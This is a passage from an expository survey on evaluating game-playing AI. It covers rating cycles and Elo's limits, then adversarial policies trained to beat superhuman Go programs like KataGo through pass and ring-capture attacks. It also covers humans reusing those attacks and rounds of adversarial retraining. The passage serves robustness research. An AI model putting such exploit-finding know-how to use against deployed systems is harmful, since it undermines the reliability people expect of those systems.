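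The StarCraft table, drawn from AlphaStar's league, is the only one of the nine known to include agents trained to exploit others. A NeurIPS reviewer remarked that the bell curve fitted the AlphaStar data less well than the data from some of the board games. The poorer fit makes the table's support for the hypothesis less clear, but it could have many causes and doesn't show that the top was wide.

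Searching for programs that beat one particular opponent in Core War can produce specialists. Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the resulting programs could beat or tie 283 of the 294, but on average each one could beat or tie only 27.9%. Training over many rounds produced much better all-rounders, including one that beat 80% of the human-written programs it faced but still lost to about 15%.

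## Ratings and match records: how far one number per player goes

Rating lists draw on millions of games, many of them between people, whereas the samples behind the spinning-top hypothesis came mostly from search programs. If one number per player predicted every pairing correctly, the listed players would form no cycles. Ratings predict results imperfectly, but cycles are only one possible reason.

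### Splitting a table of results

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* separates the part of a table of results that ratings can express from the part they can't. The first step is to convert each expected score E into the rating gap that would produce it, which is 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)) in Elo points. A score of 0.76 corresponds to a gap of 200 points, and 0.64 to a gap of 100. A player's rating is then the average of that player's gaps against everyone in the table, with a zero for the player's own entry. Whatever the ratings fail to reproduce is the cyclic part:

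gap between A and B = (rating of A − rating of B) + cyclic part.

Suppose A scores 0.76 against B, B scores 0.76 against C, and A scores 0.64 against C. These scores correspond to Elo differences of about 200, 200 and 100 points. If each player's rating is the average of its differences against all three players, counting 0 against itself, then A's rating is (0 + 200 + 100)/3 = 100, B's is (−200 + 0 + 200)/3 = 0, and C's is (−100 − 200 + 0)/3 = −100.

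| Pairing | Gap in the results | Gap in the ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 200 | 100 | +100 |
| B against C | 200 | 100 | +100 |
| A against C | 100 | 200 | −100 |

The cyclic part favours A over B, B over C and C over A by 100 points each, as in rock-paper-scissors. It is too small to reverse any result here, so A still beats C. If it grew to 300 points, A would score 0.91 against B, B 0.91 against C, and C 0.64 against A. The three would then form a cycle, but their ratings, calculated this way, would still be 100, 0 and −100.

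Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly if and only if the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A add up to zero for every three players. In the example, they add up to 200 + 200 − 100 = 300. Balduzzi and colleagues later extended the split from tables to families of agents, such as all the strategies one neural network can represent with different settings.

In real programs, the cyclic part can be large enough to make ratings pick the wrong favourite. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* uses results between seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival Go program called Zen. A version built on AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who is winning, scored 0.7 against a version built on its policy network, which suggests moves. The policy version scored 1.0 against Zen, but Zen scored 0.6 against the value version. Elo ratings for the eight programs picked the wrong favourite in two of these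 three pairings. Giving each program two extra numbers to describe its cyclic part corrected both errors, but a close fit was to be expected with 24 numbers for only 28 pairings.

### Transitive results that don't fit Elo

In the first version of the example there is no cycle, yet the results don't fit Elo. Bertrand and colleagues show that in such cases Elo can even put players in the wrong order. This table gives each player's expected scores:

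| | against A | against B | against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.57 | 0.70 | 1.27 |
| B | 0.43 | – | 0.91 | 1.34 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.09 | – | 0.39 |

A beats both B and C, but B has the highest total score because it beats C more heavily than A does. When all players meet equally often, Elo ranks them by total score. B therefore gets the highest rating, and the Elo formula wrongly predicts that B beats A.

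Bertrand and colleagues instead give each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. In Elo points, A's expected score against B becomes

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−v_A × v_B × (u_A − u_B)/400)).

The player with the greater strength is always the favourite. More consistent players win more often against weaker opponents and lose more often to stronger ones. The table above follows from strengths of 150, 100 and 0 and consistencies of 0.5, 2 and 2, so it can be fully described by two numbers per player, with A ranked first.

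Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, found transitive games in which this method also misstates who beats whom, including one that it splits into only cyclic parts. They instead compress the results before calculating ratings, so that a narrow win counts almost as much as a large one. In a transitive set without ties, stronger players beat more opponents, so ratings that mostly count wins recover the true order. A large cyclic part may therefore simply mean that the margins of victory don't fit a formula, so one has to check who beats whom to establish a cycle.

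### Records of human play

This check is difficult because most people on a rating list have never played each other. Bertrand and colleagues used 4.7 million games played by more than 40,000 strong players on the chess server Lichess between August 2019 and May 2020. To estimate winning probabilities reliably, they kept only pairs who had met many times. When they required more than 80 games per pair, the main component of the results was fully transitive. The results of 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games were less transitive than the chess results, even with a minimum of 200 games per pair. These thresholds make the estimates more accurate, but they leave a small and unusual selection of pairs who play each other repeatedly.

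Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Elo formula on eight sets of records: chess, Go, the board game renju, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the card game Hearthstone, and people's votes between answers from language models. For most sets, they calculated ratings from half the games and checked whether these improved predictions for the other half beyond what ratings fitted to that half could achieve. If the formula were correct, the ratings from the first half would add nothing. The results contradicted the formula in all eight sets. In each, the probability of such a large misfit by chance was about one in a thousand or less.

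Elo, or a close relative that also gives each player a single strength number, still predicted best in seven of the eight sets. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of games per player. A richer model can describe cycles, but it has more to estimate about each player, so its errors are larger when games are few. Their chess records contain 11.6 million games among 185,000 players, so at most one pair in about 1,500 ever met. Elo's good predictions are therefore weak evidence against cycles, since a model with cycles had too little data to do better. Elo's failure in the statistical tests is also weak evidence for cycles, because changes in players' skill would cause it too.

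The exception was Hearthstone, where the ratings were for 27 types of deck, with about 4,600 games each. A deck is closer to a fixed strategy than a person is, since someone who keeps losing to one kind of deck can switch to another. Records of people may look more transitive than records of decks partly because each person's results average over several strategies. Lin and Wu (2025), in *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games*, studied 10.2 million matches between 91 Hearthstone decks and 1.3 million between the 45 civilisations of the strategy game Age of Empires II. Their method gives each deck or civilisation a rating and a category, and learns how much each category gains or loses against each of the others. It performed best among the methods they compared that update after every match.

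### Cycles at different levels of skill

Sanjaya and colleagues looked for cycles in more than a billion human chess games from the servers Lichess and FICS. *JiangJun* did the same for more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi. Both studies grouped players by rating and treated each group as a single player. They took a group's result against another to be its average score over games with both colours, and used the Elo formula to fill in results for groups that never met. They then measured the size of the Nash clusters and counted three-player cycles.

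In xiangqi, both measures were highest for groups with average scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and fell towards either end. The chess study found the same spinning-top shape, and also found that players tend to have more trouble raising their ratings where cycles are common.

Part of this shape follows from arithmetic. A player in a three-player cycle beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so the number of such cycles a player belongs to can't exceed its wins multiplied by its losses. In a table of 100 groups, one that beats 50 others and loses to 49 can belong to as many as 2,450 cycles, while one that beats 95 and loses to four can belong to at most 380. The number of cycles per player will therefore be lower near the top of almost any table.

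Chance can add cycles among groups of nearly equal strength. If coin tosses decided every pairing, a quarter of all trios of groups would form cycles. With 50 rating groups, 10,000 xiangqi games would provide only about eight games per pairing, too few to tell a slight advantage from an even match. The chess study had far more games, so chance matters less there. But both studies average results across each rating group, which hides cases where one player regularly beats a particular, much stronger player.

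*JiangJun* also reports a cycle among three versions of a xiangqi program saved during self-play. The first version scored 0.62 against the second, the second 0.54 against the third, and the third 0.63 against the first. (The paper's text misnames the last pairing, but only this reading produces the cycle it describes.) Each pair played at least 100 games. In 100 games without draws, a player evenly matched with its opponent scores 0.54 or better about a quarter of the time. The second version's win over the third, which the cycle depends on, could easily be luck.

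### Chess engines and the effect of draws

Records of chess engines avoid some of these problems, because testers can make any two engines play as often as they like and a given version of an engine doesn't change between games. CCRL (2025), a group that has tested engines since 2005, rated 556 programs on 798,482 games of Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. Torch came first with 4,089 points and Stockfish second with 4,080, but each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unclear which should rank first, even though Torch played more than 5,000 games.

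A revised version of *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (2020) describes a cycle in another CCRL list, as it stood in 2021. Stockfish (ranked first) beat Fat Fritz (second), Fat Fritz beat Houdini (sixth), and Houdini beat Stockfish. The paper also notes that the full table of the 12 leading engines is not transitive.

The weight such a cycle deserves depends on the number of games without a draw, because only those games show which engine is better. If 90 games out of 100 are drawn, an engine exactly as good as its opponent would still win at least six of the other ten 38% of the time. A table of 12 engines also contains 220 trios, and about 55 of them would form cycles if all 12 engines were equally good and luck decided each match. Houdini's win over an engine ranked five places higher is more surprising than a win over a neighbour, but one cycle found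 by searching a whole table is still weak evidence. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the Elo formula fitted the results of about 200 chess programs poorly, which is broader evidence that ratings miss something.

Frequent draws also shrink both parts of the split. If every game between the leading engines ended in a draw, all the gaps between them would be zero, and the table would contain neither an order nor a cycle. Readers also couldn't tell from it how each engine would do against an opponent trained to beat it. To get decisive results, testers often start games from openings that favour one side and have each engine play both sides. This separates the engines better, but it measures their skill in lopsided positions that they might avoid if they chose their own openings.

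Stockfish won its twelfth Top Chess Engine Championship season title in a row in Season 29, in a final of 100 games, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. This is good evidence that no all-round rival had overtaken Stockfish during those seasons. It does little to rule out a specialist that could beat only Stockfish, because engines reach the final through their results against the field, and such an engine would not qualify.

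### Cycles from adding up tasks

When agents compete on many tasks, a cycle can appear in the combined results even if there is none within any task. Suppose three agents finish in these orders:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | B | C |
| Task 2 | B | C | A |
| Task 3 | C | A | B |

If agent A does better than B on tasks 1 and 3, B does better than C on tasks 1 and 2, and C does better than A on tasks 2 and 3, then each agent beats the next by two tasks to one, and the results form a cycle. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people vote on which of two answers they prefer, majority preferences can also form a cycle, even if every voter has a consistent ranking.

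These cycles come from counting wins. Averaging numerical scores over the tasks can't produce a cycle, because it gives each agent a single number, but the order then depends on which tasks the evaluators include and how they weight them. The cycles arise because the agents are good at different things, whereas the Go adversary beat KataGo by exploiting a flaw in it.

Equilibrium-based evaluation allows several winners in such cases. As with the top Nash cluster, the winners are the agents with positive probability in the equilibrium of the table. In the example, each of the three agents has probability one third, so all three are winners. Ma and colleagues learn a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt or a group of users. Voters see only a few agents in each context, so the method estimates the missing comparisons and corrects for errors in those estimates.

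Nash averaging, an earlier version of the idea, appeared in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. It sets agents against tasks, and it ranked human players equal to the best programs on a collection of Atari video games. Marris and colleagues object that this judges agents on the hardest tasks, when the aim is to compare them with one another. Their deviation ratings use a three-player game. Two players choose language models, and the third chooses a task and earns more the further apart the two models score on it. The method finds a stable outcome of this game and rates each model by how much a player would lose by switching to it. Adding copies of a model or a task doesn't change the ratings, whereas repeated entries distort pool averages.

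Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to results from August 2024 on the 18 tasks of LiveBench, a test for language models. Elo ratings and plain averages gave almost the same ranking. Under deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro shared first place. Each was especially good at a different task, such as a programming task for Claude and summarising for Gemini. A tie is a fair description of such a group, but it covers only the models and tasks in the table. An agent trained to beat one of the joint winners could change the result, and no rating method can account for that agent until someone adds it to the table.

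### What a rating pool leaves out

Players in a rating pool seldom train against one specific opponent, because their ratings depend on results against everyone they meet. Even if one of them did, the statistics would hardly change. Suppose 1,000 players are ranked so that the higher-ranked player always wins, except that the lowest always beats the highest. Only one of the 499,500 pairings breaks the order. It creates 998 three-player cycles, one with each remaining player, out of about 166 million trios, or roughly six in a million. The top player's average score falls by a tenth of a percentage point, but its exploitability is as high as the game allows. A small cyclic part is therefore weak evidence about a player's worst case.

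Training a new opponent against a fixed player gives more direct evidence of how exploitable that player is. *JiangJun* trained a xiangqi program of the same name against a population of its earlier versions, and the program won 99.41% of its games against people. An opponent trained to approximate a best response won 8.41% of its games against JiangJun and 25.53% against a standard self-play program about as strong as a top-ranked human. Training against a population seems to have made JiangJun harder to exploit, but a true best response may win far more than 8.41% of games. JiangJun won about 85% of its games against the standard program, so unless many of the remaining games were draws, the standard program beat JiangJun more often than the opponent trained to beat it did.

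## Adversaries trained to beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers trained adversaries to beat simulated robots before they trained any to beat the strongest Go programs.

### Simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked agents that other researchers had trained to control simulated bodies in simple sports. The victims had learned by playing older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, and could observe only how its victim behaved.

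In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker that had trained with the runner won 47% of the games. The adversary won 86%, although it never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone did not explain the adversary's wins. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker by feeding the runner a fixed, typical blocker position instead of the real one. Without the real position, the runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games, but it beat the adversary in 99%. No single ranking of the runners with and without this information predicts both results. This is not strictly a cycle, because the two runners never play each other.

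The attack did not always work. In sumo wrestling, where a fall loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of matches, one victim fell over trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The adversary also did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joints, perhaps because it controlled less of what the victim observed.

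Wang and colleagues pointed out that these victims, though among the best of their kind, performed well below human level, so such flaws might be a problem only for mediocre agents. A program that beats the best humans might be so close to an equilibrium that no opponent could gain much against it, or its flaws might take too much computation to find.

### Training against KataGo

Wang and colleagues got the idea of testing this on KataGo from a hand-made board position. They give an example of such a position, in which Black can always win simply by connecting two black groups whenever White threatens to cut them apart. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. But KataGo might never let such a position arise in a real game, so they needed an opponent that could win from an empty board.

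In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19×19, and the stones never move. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty removes the whole group from the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points they surround, and the higher score wins. In these experiments, White got 6.5 extra points for moving second.

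The adversary could play only legal moves. During training it could run KataGo's neural network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights, the numbers the network learned. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access. KataGo stayed fixed throughout.

The training method was a modified version of KataGo's. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from positions where it was the one to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

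The researchers also changed the adversary's search. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so it rejects any trap that a good reply would defeat, even if this particular opponent would never play that reply. The adversary's search instead sampled KataGo's moves from the probabilities given by KataGo's own network, so it could plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo was likely to make. This models KataGo accurately when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns within the adversary's search. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that can take about 2.5 million network evaluations for a single move, so the researchers mostly used the sampling method.

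The adversary's network began with random settings and was small, needing about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's newest network needs to evaluate a position. Against KataGo at full strength, it would have lost almost every game and had hardly any wins to learn from. Timbers and colleagues suspect this happened to their chess adversary. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using old versions that KataGo's developers had published. The adversary started against an early version and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the newest network, the researchers gave KataGo more and more visits and raised the required win rate to 75%. The longest run had 28 stages and ended with KataGo using 131,072 visits per move.

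### The pass attack

The first successful adversary took a small corner of the board and left the rest to KataGo. It then placed a few stones inside KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily have captured them, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and the adversary won on points.

The attack works because of how computers score the board. When people finish a game, they agree which stones could not avoid capture and remove them. Computers need an automatic rule, here a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which removes stray stones only from territory so secure that its owner could pass for the rest of the game without losing it. Empty areas that touch stones of both colours count for neither player. The adversary's stray stones therefore cancelled most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's own corner counted in full.

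Against KataGo's newest network playing without search, this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. In each of 250 sampled games, the network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

An earlier KataGo network without search was even easier to beat. It lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed only when passing would win.

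In *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, a discussion of the result on the forum LessWrong, one contributor objected that the adversary had won on a technicality. KataGo would have won these games under the rules people use, and the contributor thought it had probably been built to play by those. The contributor later called the situation less clear-cut than it had first appeared. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input, that it trained on the rules used in these games at least as often as on any others, and that they had switched off its optional settings for more human-like play.

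The reply is right about exploitability, which always depends on a particular set of rules. But the objection still limits what the pass attack proves about KataGo's skill. KataGo correctly judged that it could capture the stray stones, and its mistake was to stop playing before capturing them.

Another objection to the pass attack is that KataGo was not playing at superhuman strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and a little search was enough to stop the attack. Under settings close to those of ordinary matches, the adversary's win rate fell to about 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move, and at 32 visits the adversary could not beat it.

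### The cyclic attack

To look for a more serious weakness, the researchers patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The first adversary then lost all 1,600 test games, which confirmed that its wins had depended on KataGo passing too early. The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program.

This one wins by capturing a large group of stones, so its victories don't depend on unusual scoring. The capture would decide the game under human rules too. It gets KataGo to build a group in the shape of a ring, with some of the adversary's stones inside, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. A Go expert on the team analysed one typical game, in which the adversary had White and KataGo used 1,600 visits per move:

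1. White opened with weak, unusual moves. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances was above 90%, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage.
2. At move 20, White began a small group in one quarter of the board that looked certain to be captured. Elsewhere it mostly played near the edges, which left the centre to KataGo.
3. From move 74, White began to build an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, KataGo's stones around the small group joined up into a ring, and White gradually surrounded them.
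4. At move 189, White closed the last way out. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that even someone who had played for only a few months might find.
5. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could no longer save the ring or make up for its loss.

In most games that the adversary wins, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network miscounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups, which are rare in normal play.

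The adversary took a long time to find this method. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo's newest network, when that network played without search, by capturing large groups that were short of liberties but usually not rings. An early, much weaker version of KataGo resisted this attack better, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. From about 270 million steps the adversary relied mostly on rings, but it didn't start winning consistently against KataGo with 4,096 visits until near 500 million.

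### Results against KataGo with more search

The adversary used 600 visits per move in every game in this table. KataGo played without the patch and used the newest network with a reliable rating, which was from before its developers began training it on ring-shaped groups.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
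| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These results answer the objection that KataGo was searching too little. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits in its games against professionals. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Extra search helps KataGo, but the last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be luck. The true win rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. Searching even longer may not solve the problem. The researchers took five games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. Given a billion visits from those positions, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

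The estimate of 128 visits depends on a chain of ratings between programs, which can be very uncertain. For example, Timbers and colleagues had earlier used a similar method to beat a copy of AlphaZero at Go. Wang and colleagues estimated that copy's strength by comparing it with two weaker programs whose level against people is roughly known. Its estimated rating ranged from 3,174, among the top 300 players in the world, to 3,813, just below the best human. An error that large would matter little for KataGo with 4,096 visits or more, because the same rating method places it more than 600 points above the best human with only 512.

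If the players alternate colours, perfect play would guarantee KataGo an average score of at least 0.5 per game. With 4,096 visits it scored 0.027 against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. A better adversary could win more often. In five of the nine games it lost to KataGo with 1 million visits, the adversary had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. With the more accurate search, it found a winning move in all five positions, though in one case only after simulating KataGo with 100,000 visits.

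The adversary risks nearly everything on the capture. In eight sample games against KataGo with 10 million visits, which FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* lists, it won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. (FAR AI is a research organisation to which several of the Go researchers belonged.)

### The cost of finding the weakness

Wang and colleagues measured training in GPU-days, each of which is a day's work for one V100 graphics processor:

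| | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's computing | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass adversary | 20 | 0.13% | 92,000 |
| Cyclic adversary | 2,223 | 14% | 1.01 million |
| KataGo | at least 15,881 | 100% | 56.6 million |

The figure for KataGo's computing power is a minimum, so the adversaries' percentages of it may be smaller than stated. The cyclic adversary played less than 2% as many games as KataGo but used 14% as much computing power, because its later opponents searched deeply before every move. An earlier version of this adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

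The adversary took little compute to train, so it is unlikely to have won by becoming better at Go in general. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a more efficient training method could, in principle, produce a stronger all-round player with less compute than KataGo's training took. To rule this out, they needed to test the adversary against other opponents.

### Amateurs beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the Go novice who won twice against the cyclic adversary, also beat the pass adversary. FAR AI's *Human games* gives the margins as 253.5 and 314.5 points, on a board with 361 points.

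The researchers also ran the cyclic adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. This rank is better evidence of its strength than Wang's games because it covers many opponents.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts small cycles near the top, among players of similar strength, but this cycle includes both a novice and a superhuman program.

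The comparison may understate how well the adversary can play against humans, because its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have won many more games with an accurate model of its human opponents, since the adversaries often did badly even against other versions of KataGo.

One of those results gives a cycle made up only of programs. By the end of its training, the pass adversary won only about 22% of its games against an earlier KataGo network without search, but almost every game against the newest one. The newest network is stronger than the earlier one, so the adversary beats the newest network, which beats the earlier network, which beats the adversary.

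The other cycle holds only if the amateurs in it don't know how the cyclic attack works, because a strong amateur who has learned the attack can also beat KataGo.

### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues then tried the cyclic adversary on two other programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The adversary's search still modeled the opponent with KataGo's network, so it often predicted the wrong replies.

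The result against ELF OpenGo is the most direct response to doubts about whether the victims were superhuman, because it doesn't depend on estimated ratings. ELF OpenGo used a stronger network than when it beat the professionals 20–0, and just as much search. Twenty games are too few to rule out that a top professional would win a few per cent of the time, so the adversary may win no more often against ELF OpenGo than such a player would. But the adversary plays at novice level against people, and an ordinary novice would have almost no chance of winning a single game against ELF OpenGo.

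Sai, Golaxy, FineArt, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero are also vulnerable to cyclic attacks, according to FAR AI. The KataGo adversary's low win rates against other programs therefore probably underestimate how exploitable those programs are. An adversary trained separately against each one could learn how that program plays, as this one learned how KataGo plays.

### Winning by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without any help from a computer. Tseng (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, dates Pelrine's defeat of KataGo to 2022. These are the results that Wang and colleagues and FAR AI report:

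| Opponent | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, even games | its usual settings | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 with a head start of 3, 5 or 9 stones | its usual settings | won at every handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 | won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 | won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 | won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 is a customised version of KataGo that other people ran on KGS, where it was the strongest program at the time. Even in the game Pelrine lost, the attack captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. The KataGo that Pelrine beat at 100,000 visits used a newer network than the one the adversary had trained against, and FAR AI considers it at least as strong.

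Pelrine beat JBXKata005 even after giving it a nine-stone handicap, which shows how badly the program misjudges these positions. A top human player given nine extra stones at the start would almost never lose to anyone, human or computer. Pelrine still formed a group inside JBXKata005's stones and surrounded the ring that grew around it. The encirclement had several gaps, so JBXKata005 could easily have saved its stones, but it lost them and resigned.

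*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on these games, estimates that Pelrine is a sixth-dan amateur, comparable to an international master in chess. A report carried by the American Go Association places Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking. The attack takes some skill because the player must secure enough of the board for the capture to decide the game and must finish the encirclement before the program responds. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, Pelrine said that learning the attack was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult".

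These wins show that the adversary's success did not depend on memorising exact sequences of moves that only work against one network, or on consulting that network during play. Pelrine did neither, and won against programs with different networks. Someone could therefore develop an attack on a freely available program and use it against a similar one that is not.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited this weakness before them. Since then, others have used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Discovering the attack took about a million training games, but a strong player can learn it by studying a few of them.

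## Attempts to train the weakness away

The obvious remedy is to train a program against the opponent that beats it. Gleave and colleagues tried this with one of their simulated robots. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) write that the retrained robot withstood the old adversary but lost to a new one trained in the same way. It also did worse than before against its ordinary opponent.

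Go looked like an easier case because its best programs are far stronger than any human and an adversary can make only legal moves. The defence against the cyclic attack is also simple enough to explain to a novice, who only has to capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They trained new adversaries against each repaired program using Wang and colleagues' method, again giving the adversary 600 visits per move.

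Tseng and colleagues measure a defence partly by the computing power needed to beat it. A copy of the victim would win half its games against the victim, so reaching a 50% win rate never has to take more computing power than training the victim did. An adversary reveals a weakness if it reaches that rate with much less. They also ask how quickly the victim recovers when given more search, and whether an ordinary human who took over at the critical moment would avoid the losing move. In every program they tested, they found losing moves that an amateur would have avoided.

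### Hand-made positions in KataGo's training

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began training it against the cyclic attack in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring.

The new networks defended well against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of its games against a network from May 2023 using 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the strongest network from the end of 2023, which had received a full year of this training.

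One of their adversaries started from a version of the original saved before it had learned to build rings, and it learned a different attack. Most Go rules include a superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly offers it two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position. A group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead then survives, which is disastrous for KataGo.

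This gift adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo with 512 visits, although the researchers estimate that the network is superhuman at about 64. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves they forbid, but Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions don't change with the superko rule. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where they are harmless, and Wu's best guess is that the network treats them as harmless everywhere. The danger is only two or three moves away, so search finds it easily, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits.

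Another adversary, made by training a cyclic one further, did better against search, winning 65% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits and 27% with 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's new training left fewer kinds of ring that still worked.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Including the earlier adversary it started from, its training took 9% as much computing power as KataGo's, but the last stage took only 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511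 used to train the network it beat. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

That network is the newest one the researchers attacked. In the same month, KataGo's developers began releasing larger, stronger networks, which the researchers left out because they would have had to change their software. The results therefore don't cover those networks or any released later.

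Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten earlier programs by hand, also beat the network from the end of 2023. Pelrine won with the large ring on the third attempt when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win by copying the adversary that always builds the same shape, with KataGo using 512 visits. The gift trick worked by hand only when KataGo used a single visit, because a person can't balance the rest of the board precisely enough to make the gift look like the best move.

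### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that somebody has already noticed. The next defence therefore automated the search for new ones:

1. The researchers took KataGo's network from 2022, which had no training on rings, and the original cyclic adversary.
2. They trained the victim until its results against the adversary stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
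3. They froze the victim and trained the adversary further, until it beat the new victim or used up its computing budget.
4. They repeated the last two steps until they had nine new victims and nine new adversaries.

In each round, the victim using 256 visits soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary, though it rarely reached 100%. With enough search it also beat all the earlier adversaries, and each new adversary tended to beat all the earlier victims. The process therefore didn't cycle the way self-play does in rock-paper-scissors. Tseng and colleagues attribute the victims' success against earlier adversaries to their training data, which still included games from every earlier round.

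The ninth adversary still won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it, in ways that make little difference to a human defender.

The ninth adversary had trained against the whole series of victims, an advantage an outsider would lack. The researchers therefore trained a new adversary against only the final victim, again starting from the early version that didn't yet build rings. It still learned to build them, but in a more complicated form. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture and gets the victim to link parts of the victim's ring with two pairs of stones separated by a gap, a formation that is normally reliable. When the adversary threatens to cut one of these links, the victim repairs it instead of making a capture, and the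 adversary captures the whole ring on the next move.

This adversary was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the victim, and it won 81% of its games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training had stopped helping. Another new adversary was trained starting from the finished cyclic adversary and opens its games with several passes. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

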